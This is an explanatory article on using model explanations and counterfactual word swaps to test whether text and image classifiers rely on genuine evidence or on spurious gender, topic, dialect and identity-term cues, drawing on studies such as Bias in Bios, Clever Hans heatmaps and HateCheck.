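# Using model explanations to check whether a classifier relies on genuine evidence or on gender, topic and ethnic bias

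## What it means for a classifier to rely on genuine evidence

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. Social media companies use classifiers to separate toxic posts from harmless ones, and recruiters use them to sort biographies by occupation. Developers collect examples that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The training procedure uses the labels but not people's reasons for choosing them, so the model can learn to rely on any feature that correlates with a label. In text about people, that feature can be a gendered pronoun, the subject of a post or the name of an ethnic group.

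Model explanation methods are used to find out why a trained model gave a particular output. They may produce a score for each word, an altered copy of the input that changes the result, a description of features inside the network, or a reason written out by a language model. They can help check whether a classifier relied on genuine evidence, meaning features that bear on the label by the task's own definition, or on a spurious cue, meaning a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not bear on it. For example, an insult is genuine evidence that a post is toxic, but the word "Muslim" is a spurious cue, even if most of the training posts that contain it are abusive.

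### Why a good test score leaves the question open

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, a random part of the labelled collection that they set aside before training. This test can detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect reliance on a spurious cue that occurs in both parts of the collection. Because the split is random, nearly all such cues occur in both.

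Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on pictures like the training ones, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on more pictures from the same source would not show which rule the network had learned, because rules based on shape, position and pixel count all get them right. The same problem occurs with photographs, where a network may recognise cows on grass but fail on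 a cow on a beach.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the idea in symbols. Split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part, and let $y$ be the thing to predict. Then

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp\!\!\!\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp\!\!\!\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment,}$$

where $\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In training, the spurious part carries information about $y$ that the core part lacks. In deployment it carries none, so a model that relies on it goes wrong.

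This definition works well for grass and star positions but less well for gender. A pronoun may still predict occupation after the model is deployed, because the labour market that produced the training data still exists. The second condition then fails, so the pronoun no longer counts as spurious under this definition. For social cues, what counts as genuine evidence has to depend on how the task is defined. Being a woman is not part of what makes someone a nurse, so a pronoun is not genuine evidence that someone is a nurse, however many nurses are women.

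### The horse and the newsgroups

The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) presents two early demonstrations together. One, involving photographs of horses, comes from *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs of everyday things. (The test used the 2007 edition, though the tutorial gives 2012.) One classifier was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of a picture. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the true horse photographs above the rest, was 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

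The researchers then computed heatmaps, which divide a model's output score among the pixels that contributed to it. The deep network's score came from pixels on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's score came from a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The photographs came from Flickr, where many of the horse pictures carried such a watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the participants of the PASCAL competition noticed this for years.

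A heatmap can be wrong about the model, so it matters that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested theirs in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's output weakened sharply, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts Pfungst's finding that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been responding to the questioner's posture.

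The old Fisher vector model relied on the tag where there was one, but it had also learned something about horses. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, too few to account for a score of 80%. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the model's heatmaps by similarity, they found that it also responded to a horse with its rider, and to hurdles and other surroundings of riding. The deep network had a shortcut of its own. It needed square pictures, so the developers had padded the borders, and in aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Researchers had inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes by eye and missed this. Deep networks can also rely on the tag: in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), another one trained on the 2007 photographs gave the tag high relevance in a horse picture.

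The tutorial's other demonstration used text. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, trained models to sort posts from internet newsgroups into twenty topics, with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 from a different period for testing. A neural network reached 80.19% accuracy, and a simpler model that uses only how often each word occurs reached 80.10%. The researchers then scored the words. For the newsgroup on space, the network's top words were "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA", while the word-count model's list included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". Of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training posts, 79.1% were in the space group, presumably because a regular contributor had that name. For the medical group, the pronoun "she" came twentieth in the word-count model's list because one medical post in the test set used it eighteen times.

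This is firmer evidence in one respect than a heatmap of a deep network. The word-count model is linear, so its score is a sum of one term per word, and "henry" certainly pushed posts towards "space". It is harder to say whether relying on such names is a fault. The test posts came from a different period and the model was still as accurate as the network, so the names cannot have done much harm there, but they would be useless in a forum with different contributors.

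### The claim that explanations can validate a model

In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Du, Liu and Hu (2018) write that explanations could help people examine whether a model has used true evidence or biases that are widespread in training data. They add that models may rely on gender and ethnic biases, and that explanations could identify when they do, so that models do not violate ethical and legal requirements.

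*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) studied, among other systems, a network that answers questions about photographs. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the network correctly answered "very". Word scores suggested that the answer depended on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". When the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the answer was still "very". Over the whole validation set, the network kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color". It kept 44.3% with no question at all, so most of the remaining accuracy came from the picture. This is good evidence that word scores can expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons, but the experiment did not involve gender or ethnicity.

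The survey's only reference for its claim about gender and ethnicity is Dix's *Human Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition Techniques* (1991), a book chapter that reports no trained model. Dix imagines a company that recruits staff with a neural network and asks how it could be sure of obeying discrimination law. Withholding each candidate's sex and race would not be enough, because other facts about a candidate can act as proxies, meaning they carry the same information. Dix also doubts that neural networks can be explained at all, and considers decision trees, whose steps a person can read one by one, more promising where someone suspects discrimination. The chapter raises a sensible worry but offers no measurements, so the survey's claim may be true but needs support from elsewhere.

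Du and colleagues distinguish local from global explanations. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as why a model labelled a particular photograph "horse". A global explanation describes how the model works in general, and in their usage it comes from inspecting the model's structure and parameters. A heatmap averaged over many pictures, or a list of top words for a whole newsgroup, falls somewhere between the two. A local explanation that shows no bias on one input is very little evidence that the model will be unbiased on the next.

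The claim also depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. An explanation can make sense to a reader even when the model works differently. If a method ranks "she" as the most important word in a biography, either the model relies on gender or the method is poor. Du and colleagues call it extremely hard to tell which, and describe measuring faithfulness as an open problem. An unfaithful method could also list only harmless words and so make a biased model look unbiased, which is at least as worrying for this purpose. Removing the copyright tag and rewording the question about bricks got around this difficulty, because the researchers changed the input and observed the output.

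### Correlation, reliance and outcome

Suppose a classifier gives every post a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and a platform hides any post that scores above 0.5. In this invented example, the post "My Muslim neighbour brought us soup" scores 0.62, so the platform hides it. The same sentence scores 0.20 with "Christian" in place of "Muslim", and 0.30 with "Jewish". The three words are identity terms, words that name a social group and are not slurs. The altered sentences are counterfactual inputs, copies in which one feature changes and the rest stays the same.

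Most people would call this classifier biased, and reasonably so, but the word runs together three different questions:

- Does the cue correlate with the label in the data? Here, do the training posts that contain "Muslim" carry the toxic label more often than other posts?
- Does the model use the cue? This is reliance, the degree to which the output depends on the word.
- Do outcomes differ between groups? Here, does the platform wrongly hide more posts that mention Muslims than posts that mention Christians?

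Swapping the word shows only whether the classifier relies on it in that one sentence. It gives no figure for the training posts or the platform as a whole. People often infer one of these three answers from another, but any of them can be yes while the others are no.

A classifier may not use a cue even when the cue correlates strongly with the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for cues in a large collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of contradiction were about ten times as high with this cue as without it (odds ratio 10.01). The researchers had a language model rewrite the pairs to remove the cue while keeping the meaning, then measured how much each classifier's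 probabilities changed. Neither of the two networks they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, used this cue. Three other cues for contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, a difference that statistics of the data could not have predicted, because both networks had trained on the same pairs.

A classifier can also rely on a word without harming anyone and without bias in its labelled data. In the invented classifier, changing "Christian" to "Jewish" raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30, so the output depends on the word. But both posts stay up, and if the same is true of other posts, nobody is worse off. The reliance need not come from the labelled posts either. The developers might have balanced them so that posts containing each word were labelled toxic equally often, and the association might have come from a language model pretrained on general web text.

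Outcomes can also differ between groups when the model makes no use of group membership. Dix notes that women in Britain had generally received a less effective scientific education than men. A recruitment model that used only details of scientific training, for a job that requires it, would then select fewer women. In this case sex would still correlate with the label in the data, but error rates can differ between groups without any such correlation. Geirhos and colleagues mention face recognition networks with high error rates on faces from minority groups, and a shortage of training photographs of a group could produce such a gap on its own.

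Detecting a gap in outcomes requires counting correct predictions for each group. A common measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across all combinations of a test example's label and the group it mentions. Ravuru and Srivastava measured it for a BERT toxicity classifier on CivilComments, a public collection of online comments annotated for eight identities. With two labels, this makes sixteen combinations. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy in the worst combination was 59.0%.

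That figure could have more than one cause. The classifier might treat identity terms as signs of toxicity, or the comments in that combination might be harder to judge. There is some evidence for the first explanation. The researchers had mined ten cues from the comments, and six of the cues contained identity terms. When they edited out the cues one at a time, nine of the ten edits shifted BERT's output.

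## How gender, topic and ethnicity come to predict the label in training data

A classifier usually picks up a spurious cue from its training data. The data may reflect an unequal society, so that even a fair sample of biographies contains few female surgeons. Collectors may search in places where a harmless word happens to occur alongside abuse, and annotators may mistake harmless posts for offensive ones.

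*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) sorts such correlations by their causes. In confounding, a common cause produces both the cue and the label. For example, a person's gender determines the pronouns in their biography and, through the labour market, affects their likely occupation. In selection bias, the cue and the label may be unrelated outside the dataset, but the way researchers choose examples makes them correlate. In other cases, the label produces the cue. Biased labelling fits none of these categories well, because the cue influences the label, as when an annotator marks a text "offensive" after seeing a dialect word.

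Testing a classifier on randomly chosen new posts will often reveal a cue that came from how the training posts were selected. It will not reveal a cue that came from labelling if similar annotators label the new posts, because the test then counts the annotators' mistake as the right answer.

### Gender in biographies

The standard dataset for studying gender comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They took the label from the opening sentence, and the classifier had to predict it from the rest of the biography. They inferred each person's gender from pronouns and treated it as binary.

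They trained three classifiers. One used only which words occurred in the biography, another averaged numerical representations of the words, and the third was a neural network that read the words in order. For each occupation $y$ they measured the gap between the sexes:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{female},y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{female}, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{male}, Y=y),$$

where $Y$ is the true occupation and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. The word-occurrence classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6% of those the classifier recognised. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would therefore start from a pool with even fewer women than the profession. The same pattern held across occupations: the correlation between the gap and the share of women in the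 occupation was 0.85.

Some of this came directly from gendered words. When the researchers removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the pronouns and titles, the word-occurrence classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of the biographies, the classifier using averaged representations for 12.2%, and the network for 4.6%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and eleven gendered words, such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, but they remained very large for some occupations. The correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-occurrence classifier, from 0.86 to 0.71 for the averaged representations, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the network.

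The edited biographies still contained information about gender. The researchers trained a model to predict gender from the edited text, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations. It was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The words it attended to most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation network also gave "women" more weight when it had trained without pronouns, which suggests that it used the word as a proxy for gender. A large weight shows that the network drew strongly on a word when it summarised the biography, but does not prove that removing the word would change the prediction.

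A network trained on biographies with the pronouns deleted still responded to pronouns. When the researchers tested it on biographies with the pronouns left in, it gave "she" more weight than a network trained with the pronouns included. Its word representations came from earlier training on web text, so it could treat "she" like related words in the biographies it trained on. A developer who deletes pronouns from the training text would therefore also have to delete them from every biography the model later receives.

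Reliance on gender may not explain the whole remaining gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women may describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of the same occupation. Such specialities, like scientific training in Dix's recruitment example, could produce a gap without any proxy for gender. The study does not separate these causes, and the same ambiguity affects later attempts to remove gender from a network's internal features.

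A classifier's reliance on gender also depends on the other evidence available. Grunenwald and colleagues took pairs of occupations from the same collection, one mostly male and one mostly female. They chose training biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one half and 80% of the other, and test biographies in which gender always contradicted it. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 28.3% on the five pairs closest in meaning and 58.4% on the five most distant. Accuracy was 77.3% for rappers and paralegals but only 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals, where the classifier was mostly following gender. Similarity doesn't fully explain these differences, since the classifier did slightly worse on rappers and psychologists than on chiropractors and nurses. The researchers had also made a quarter of the labels noisy and strengthened the link with gender, so the figures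 show how strong the reliance can become in altered data and don't measure it on the original biographies.

### Topic and the search for abuse

Only between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, according to an estimate cited by Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) in *Detection of Abusive Language*. A random sample would therefore contain very few abusive posts, so researchers usually look where they expect abuse. Waseem and Hovy, who built one of the most widely used collections, searched Twitter for words likely to occur alongside abuse. Many of the tweets they found were about whether women should be football commentators, and many of those were sexist. Since they did not add ordinary tweets about football, the words "football", "sport" and "commentator" in their collection appeared almost only in abusive tweets.

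Wiegand and colleagues found such words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(w,\text{abusive}) = \log_2 \frac{P(w,\text{abusive})}{P(w)\,P(\text{abusive})} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{abusive}\mid w)}{P(\text{abusive})}.$$

Suppose a word occurs in 100 of 10,000 posts, annotators labelled 90 of those 100 abusive, and 20% of all posts have that label. The word and the label then occur together in 0.9% of posts. If they were independent, they would occur together in $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.2\%$. The ratio is 4.5, and the score is its base-2 logarithm, about 2.2 bits. A score of zero would mean that the word and the label are independent, and a negative score would mean that the word is more common in harmless posts.

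With a base rate of 20%, no word can have a PMI above $\log_2(1/0.2)$, or about 2.3 bits. A word that occurs only once, in an abusive post, gets exactly that score and outranks the word in the example, although one post is hardly any evidence. The maximum also depends on the base rate, so scores from different collections are hard to compare. Most importantly here, PMI measures correlation and does not distinguish genuine evidence from a spurious cue. In a Twitter collection that was close to a random sample, the ten highest-ranked words were all insults, slurs or profanity. In Waseem and Hovy's collection, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and a person has to recognize that these are suspect.

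Wiegand and colleagues also checked whether a classifier used these words. They trained one on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, while the researchers judged that at most 5% were. In a separate test, they removed 25 topic words from the original collection, and the classifier's F1 score fell from 80.5 to 74.7, so part of its original score came from recognising the topic. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 100.

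Authorship also predicted the label in these tweets. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could do well by learning the habits of these three accounts, much as the newsgroup classifier learned the name "henry". When Wiegand and colleagues tested the classifier on five other collections, its F1 score was between 53 and 62. Topic and author probably explain much of that drop, but the collections also define abuse differently, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

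A topic can also become a sign that a post is harmless. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) studied about 160,000 comments from the discussion pages for Wikipedia articles. Their topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, found twenty topics. Eleven were about running Wikipedia, such as editing, citing sources and deleting pages. These eleven topics covered 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

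When the researchers trained a classifier on these eleven topics alone, it labelled many ordinary tweets toxic, apparently because the tweets did not resemble discussions about editing. When they instead removed only the harmless comments on these topics from the full collection, the new classifier did better on every type of tweet they tested. It recognised 67% of hateful tweets, up from 62%, and 97% of normal ones, up from 96%. The F1 score on Wikipedia comments stayed at 89, so testing on those comments alone would not have shown the improvement.

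This kind of bias can also arise without keyword searches. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, examined collections of texts in which volunteers described a time they felt a given emotion. People tend to recall major events, so texts about death were often labelled as sadness and texts about accidents as fear. A classifier trained on such texts may label a sentence about organising an aunt's funeral as sad even if the writer was proud of organising it. In one of the collections, performance fell from 68 to 59 out of 100 when the test texts were about a topic missing from the training data.

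### Identity terms and dialect

Ethnic bias can enter through the same searches. In another collection that Wiegand and colleagues examined, about 14% of posts were abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. The pointwise mutual information between the word and the abusive label was therefore about 2.5 bits. In a third collection, gathered from Facebook pages on contentious subjects, common Arabic first names such as "Nahid" correlated strongly with abuse.

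Identity terms can be over-represented in toxic comments even when the comments weren't collected by searching for particular subjects. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied 127,820 Wikipedia comments. Annotators had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers counted how often identity terms occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below shows the PMI calculated from their percentages.

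| Term | Toxic comments containing it | All comments containing it | PMI with "toxic" (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 2.6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 2.3 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 2.0 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 0.2 |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | −1.6 |

If the 9.6% toxicity rate in the researchers' test set also holds here, about 58% of comments with "gay" were toxic, compared with about 19% of those with "muslim". A word can therefore raise a toxicity score even though most comments containing it are harmless. The figures for rare words are unreliable because 0.01% of the toxic comments is about one comment.

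Two datasets that grew out of this work recur in research on bias. The first, usually called the Jigsaw data, is an enlarged set of the Wikipedia comments, with 312,737 comments, that was used in a public competition. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced the second, CivilComments. Crowd workers annotated its comments for identity, so researchers can compare errors across groups on real comments without depending on a fixed list of words.

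A post can also reveal its author's ethnicity through dialect, even when it mentions no group. African American English is common among African Americans but not unique to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier, on pairs of phrases. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, scored 95%.

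To study this on a larger scale, Sap and colleagues used a model that estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English from the words it contains. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in a collection of 24,783 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in another of 99,996. They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier reproduced their labels. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore have given the false impression that the classifier worked better for African Americans.

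In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same result with five sets of tweets. Every classifier they trained flagged tweets in the dialect more often than tweets in standard English.

Such correlations might exist because tweets in the dialect really were more offensive in these collections, particularly where researchers had searched for offensive words. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which annotators rated 1,351 tweets. They told some annotators the likely dialect and asked others to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in the dialect could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), annotators gave an average answer of 0.55 without this information and 0.44 with either version of it. Since the tweets were the same, the labels must depend partly on what annotators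 know about the author. It is less clear which labels are better, since three quarters of the annotators were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) sorted 75,023 tweets from the larger collection into thirty topics, two of which were closely tied to the labels "abusive" and "hateful". The topic containing angry outbursts, personal attacks and pornography was slightly less common in the dialect, while the one consisting of cursing was much more common. One of the most typical tweets in the cursing topic complained fondly about Mississippi, and the researchers doubted that such tweets were meant as abuse.

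Both studies have a weakness, which Davidson and Bhattacharya acknowledge. The dialect model may respond to the same curse words as the annotators, which would exaggerate the correlation. Sap and colleagues partly address this, because they also ran their classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their own race. On those tweets, the classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to call African American users' tweets offensive. The factor was more than two for tweets the dialect model had picked out, so some exaggeration is plausible, but the effect does not disappear.

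A controlled experiment shows that an imbalance in the labels is enough for a classifier to pick up an author's style. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise positive and negative tweets. Half the training tweets were positive and half were by black authors, but 80% of the white authors' tweets were positive and 80% of the black authors' were negative. The network then misclassified 63% of black authors' positive tweets as negative, compared with 21% of white authors' positive tweets. The difference was small when the training data was balanced. In one example, the words "yup" and "goin" led the network to classify a friendly message as negative.

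### Deciding what counts as evidence

The word "football" is clearly not evidence of abuse, but other cues are harder to classify. Dixon and colleagues include "queer" in their list of identity terms that a toxicity classifier should not penalise. Sap and colleagues give it as an example of a reclaimed slur, a word that a group has adopted for itself but can still offend when outsiders use it. If an explanation correctly shows that a classifier flagged a post because of this word, whether that is a fault depends on whether the word was an insult in that post. This may depend on who wrote the post, and the classifier usually receives only the text.

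The task's definition does not always settle the matter, because collections define the task differently. Under Waseem and Hovy's rules, any tweet that used a racial or sexist slur counted as racist or sexist. The larger of Sap and colleagues' two collections defined hateful tweets as those that express hatred of a group or are intended to demean its members. A reclaimed slur between friends meets the first definition but not the second. Under the Wikipedia rule, the label depends on whether the reader would leave the discussion.

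These differences affect what a classifier detects. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's Wikipedia classifier recognised 94% of generally abusive tweets, but only 35% of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy's annotators labelled racist and 26% of those they labelled sexist. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) report in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* that other researchers questioned 10–15% of the labels in two widely used collections, one of them the Jigsaw data.

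Negative emotion is relevant to abuse but does not establish it. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, give the example that calling a group "disgusting" is abusive, but telling someone to stop calling the group "disgusting" is not. In their view, a classifier errs when it treats negative emotion as sufficient for abuse regardless of context, though they do not call the emotion a spurious cue.

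They tested three classifiers on 140 hateful and 140 harmless sentences of this kind. Their measure averages the error rate over all possible cut-off scores, so a classifier that cannot tell the two kinds apart gets 0.50. The classifier trained on Jigsaw data got 0.40, the one trained on CivilComments got 0.41, and the one trained on the TweetEval tweets got 0.50. None of them handled context well. An explanation that highlights "disgusting" would be reasonable for the abusive sentence but would expose an error in the harmless one, so explanations cannot be judged by a list of acceptable words alone.

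Some topics attract more abuse than others. In the Wikipedia data, six topics that mostly concerned nationality, religion, sexuality or personal disputes had toxicity rates averaging 16%, against about 10% overall. Such topics are statistical evidence of toxicity, and a moderator could reasonably use them to decide which posts to read first. Deleting a post because of its topic is much harder to justify, because the topic is not what makes the post abusive. Dixon and colleagues point out that even sorting can be unfair. If a site reviews every comment before publishing it, comments that mention "gay" might be reviewed first and appear sooner than the rest.

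The sharpest disagreement is over whether an author's identity can count as evidence. Liu and colleagues assume that language revealing an author's race, age or gender never should. This is easy to accept for sentiment, because "goin" does not make a message less friendly. But it conflicts with Sap and colleagues' conclusion that the text alone does not determine whether a tweet is offensive. Their annotators used the author's dialect to decide that some tweets were harmless, and a classifier that followed Liu and colleagues' rule would have to ignore dialect. If an explanation showed that a classifier had lowered a tweet's toxicity score because of its dialect, this would be bias under Liu and colleagues' rule but a correct reading of the tweet under Sap and colleagues' view. The developer has to choose between these standards before using the explanation to judge whether the classifier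 is at fault.

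## Changing the input to see whether the decision changes

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on a feature is to change only that feature and compare the outputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the copyright tag out of horse pictures, and De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns in biographies. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can also test a commercial classifier this way.

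In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) applied the test to toxicity classification. An ordinary classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Only one word differs between the sentences, so that word must account for the whole gap in the ratings.

Testers can also delete a cue or insert one. In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) suspected that a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant relied on the black frames around some photographs. Removing an unwanted feature from a picture is often difficult, so they added frames instead. Adding a frame changed the prediction from benign to malignant in 22% of cases.

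### Putting a number on the change

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measure the effect of a swap as individual unfairness, which is how far the model's probability for its own prediction moves when the group changes. For a post $x$ that mentions group $g$,

$$\text{IU}(x) = \left|\, f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \in G,\; g' \neq g} f_{\hat{y}}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|,$$

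where $G$ is the set of groups under comparison, $\hat{y}$ is the label the classifier predicts for the original post, $f_{\hat{y}}$ is the probability it gives that label, and $x^{(g')}$ is the post with group $g'$ in place of $g$.

In the invented example from earlier, "My Muslim neighbour brought us soup" has a toxicity score of 0.62, so the predicted label is "toxic". Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" gives a score of 0.20, and replacing it with "Jewish" gives 0.30, for an average of 0.25. Individual unfairness is therefore 0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37.

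If the original post is the one about a Jewish neighbour, the classifier labels it "harmless" with a probability of 0.70. That probability is 0.38 for the Muslim version and 0.80 for the Christian one. Their average is 0.59, which is close to the original, so individual unfairness is only 0.11. The two changes partly cancel out because they are in opposite directions, so a low value of individual unfairness can hide a large change for one particular group. Garg and colleagues instead average the absolute size of each change, which gives 0.21 for the same post.

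Wang and colleagues calculated the measure for comments from CivilComments. For BERT, it averaged 3.2 percentage points when they swapped black and white, 0.7 for female and male, and 1.3 for Christian, Muslim and Jewish. For Qwen3-4B, a language model they asked whether each comment was hate speech, the averages were 2.6, 2.4 and 3.3. These are much smaller than in the invented example. But a plainly abusive comment will usually stay abusive whichever group it mentions, so the average can be small even if a few other comments shift a lot.

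Swapping one group for another also misses a penalty that all the groups share. If all three versions of the neighbour sentence scored 0.62, individual unfairness would be zero, yet the platform would hide a friendly message about any of the three. To notice this, a tester would have to try "My neighbour brought us soup", which names no group. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) provides some evidence that this happens in practice. Replacing one identity term with another lowered Perspective's toxicity score by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.17 for deleting material and 0.15 for having a language model rewrite the text. The researchers suspect that the classifier treats all mentions of religion as similarly toxic. But deletion and rewriting also change more of the text, which could explain part of the difference.

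Developers could use the swap test to choose between versions of a classifier. Wang and colleagues ranked several versions by their individual unfairness on a few hundred comments, and this ranking predicted the ranking on new comments more reliably than word scores did. It matched perfectly for the four versions of Qwen3-4B. But neither method did better than chance at predicting which versions would have the smallest gaps in error rates between groups, so developers still have to measure those gaps directly.

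### Ready-made sentences for swapping

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate to choose 29 kinds of sentence, 18 hateful and 11 not. Most sentences come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]" and "I love [IDENTITY]", which they filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the final set has 3,728.

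Every sentence has a correct label, so HateCheck can also expose a classifier that treats all groups equally badly. The researchers tested two commercial classifiers, Perspective and SiftNinja, in the winter of 2020–21, and two versions of BERT they had trained on the tweet collections from Sap and colleagues' study. The table gives the percentage of sentences each classifier labelled correctly.

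| Classifier | Neutral, e.g. "I live with two [IDENTITY]" | Positive, e.g. "I love [IDENTITY]" | All hateful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller collection | 20.6 | 21.7 | 75.5 |
| BERT, larger collection | 58.7 | 52.9 | 65.5 |
| Perspective | 84.1 | 54.0 | 89.5 |
| SiftNinja | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.0 |

SiftNinja classified every positive sentence correctly only because it called almost everything harmless. Perspective labelled 46% of the positive sentences hateful, but a comparison between groups would have shown almost nothing wrong, because its accuracy on the templates was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group. The BERT trained on the smaller collection was right on only 34.9% of the templates about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. The templates are identical apart from the group, so the word for the group must be responsible for the difference.

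A good result on HateCheck is weaker evidence than a bad one because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, passing a test shows only that the classifier lacks one particular weakness. Its test sentences average nine words, so a classifier that handles "I love immigrants" correctly may still fail on a long argument about immigration. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

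### Searching for cues automatically

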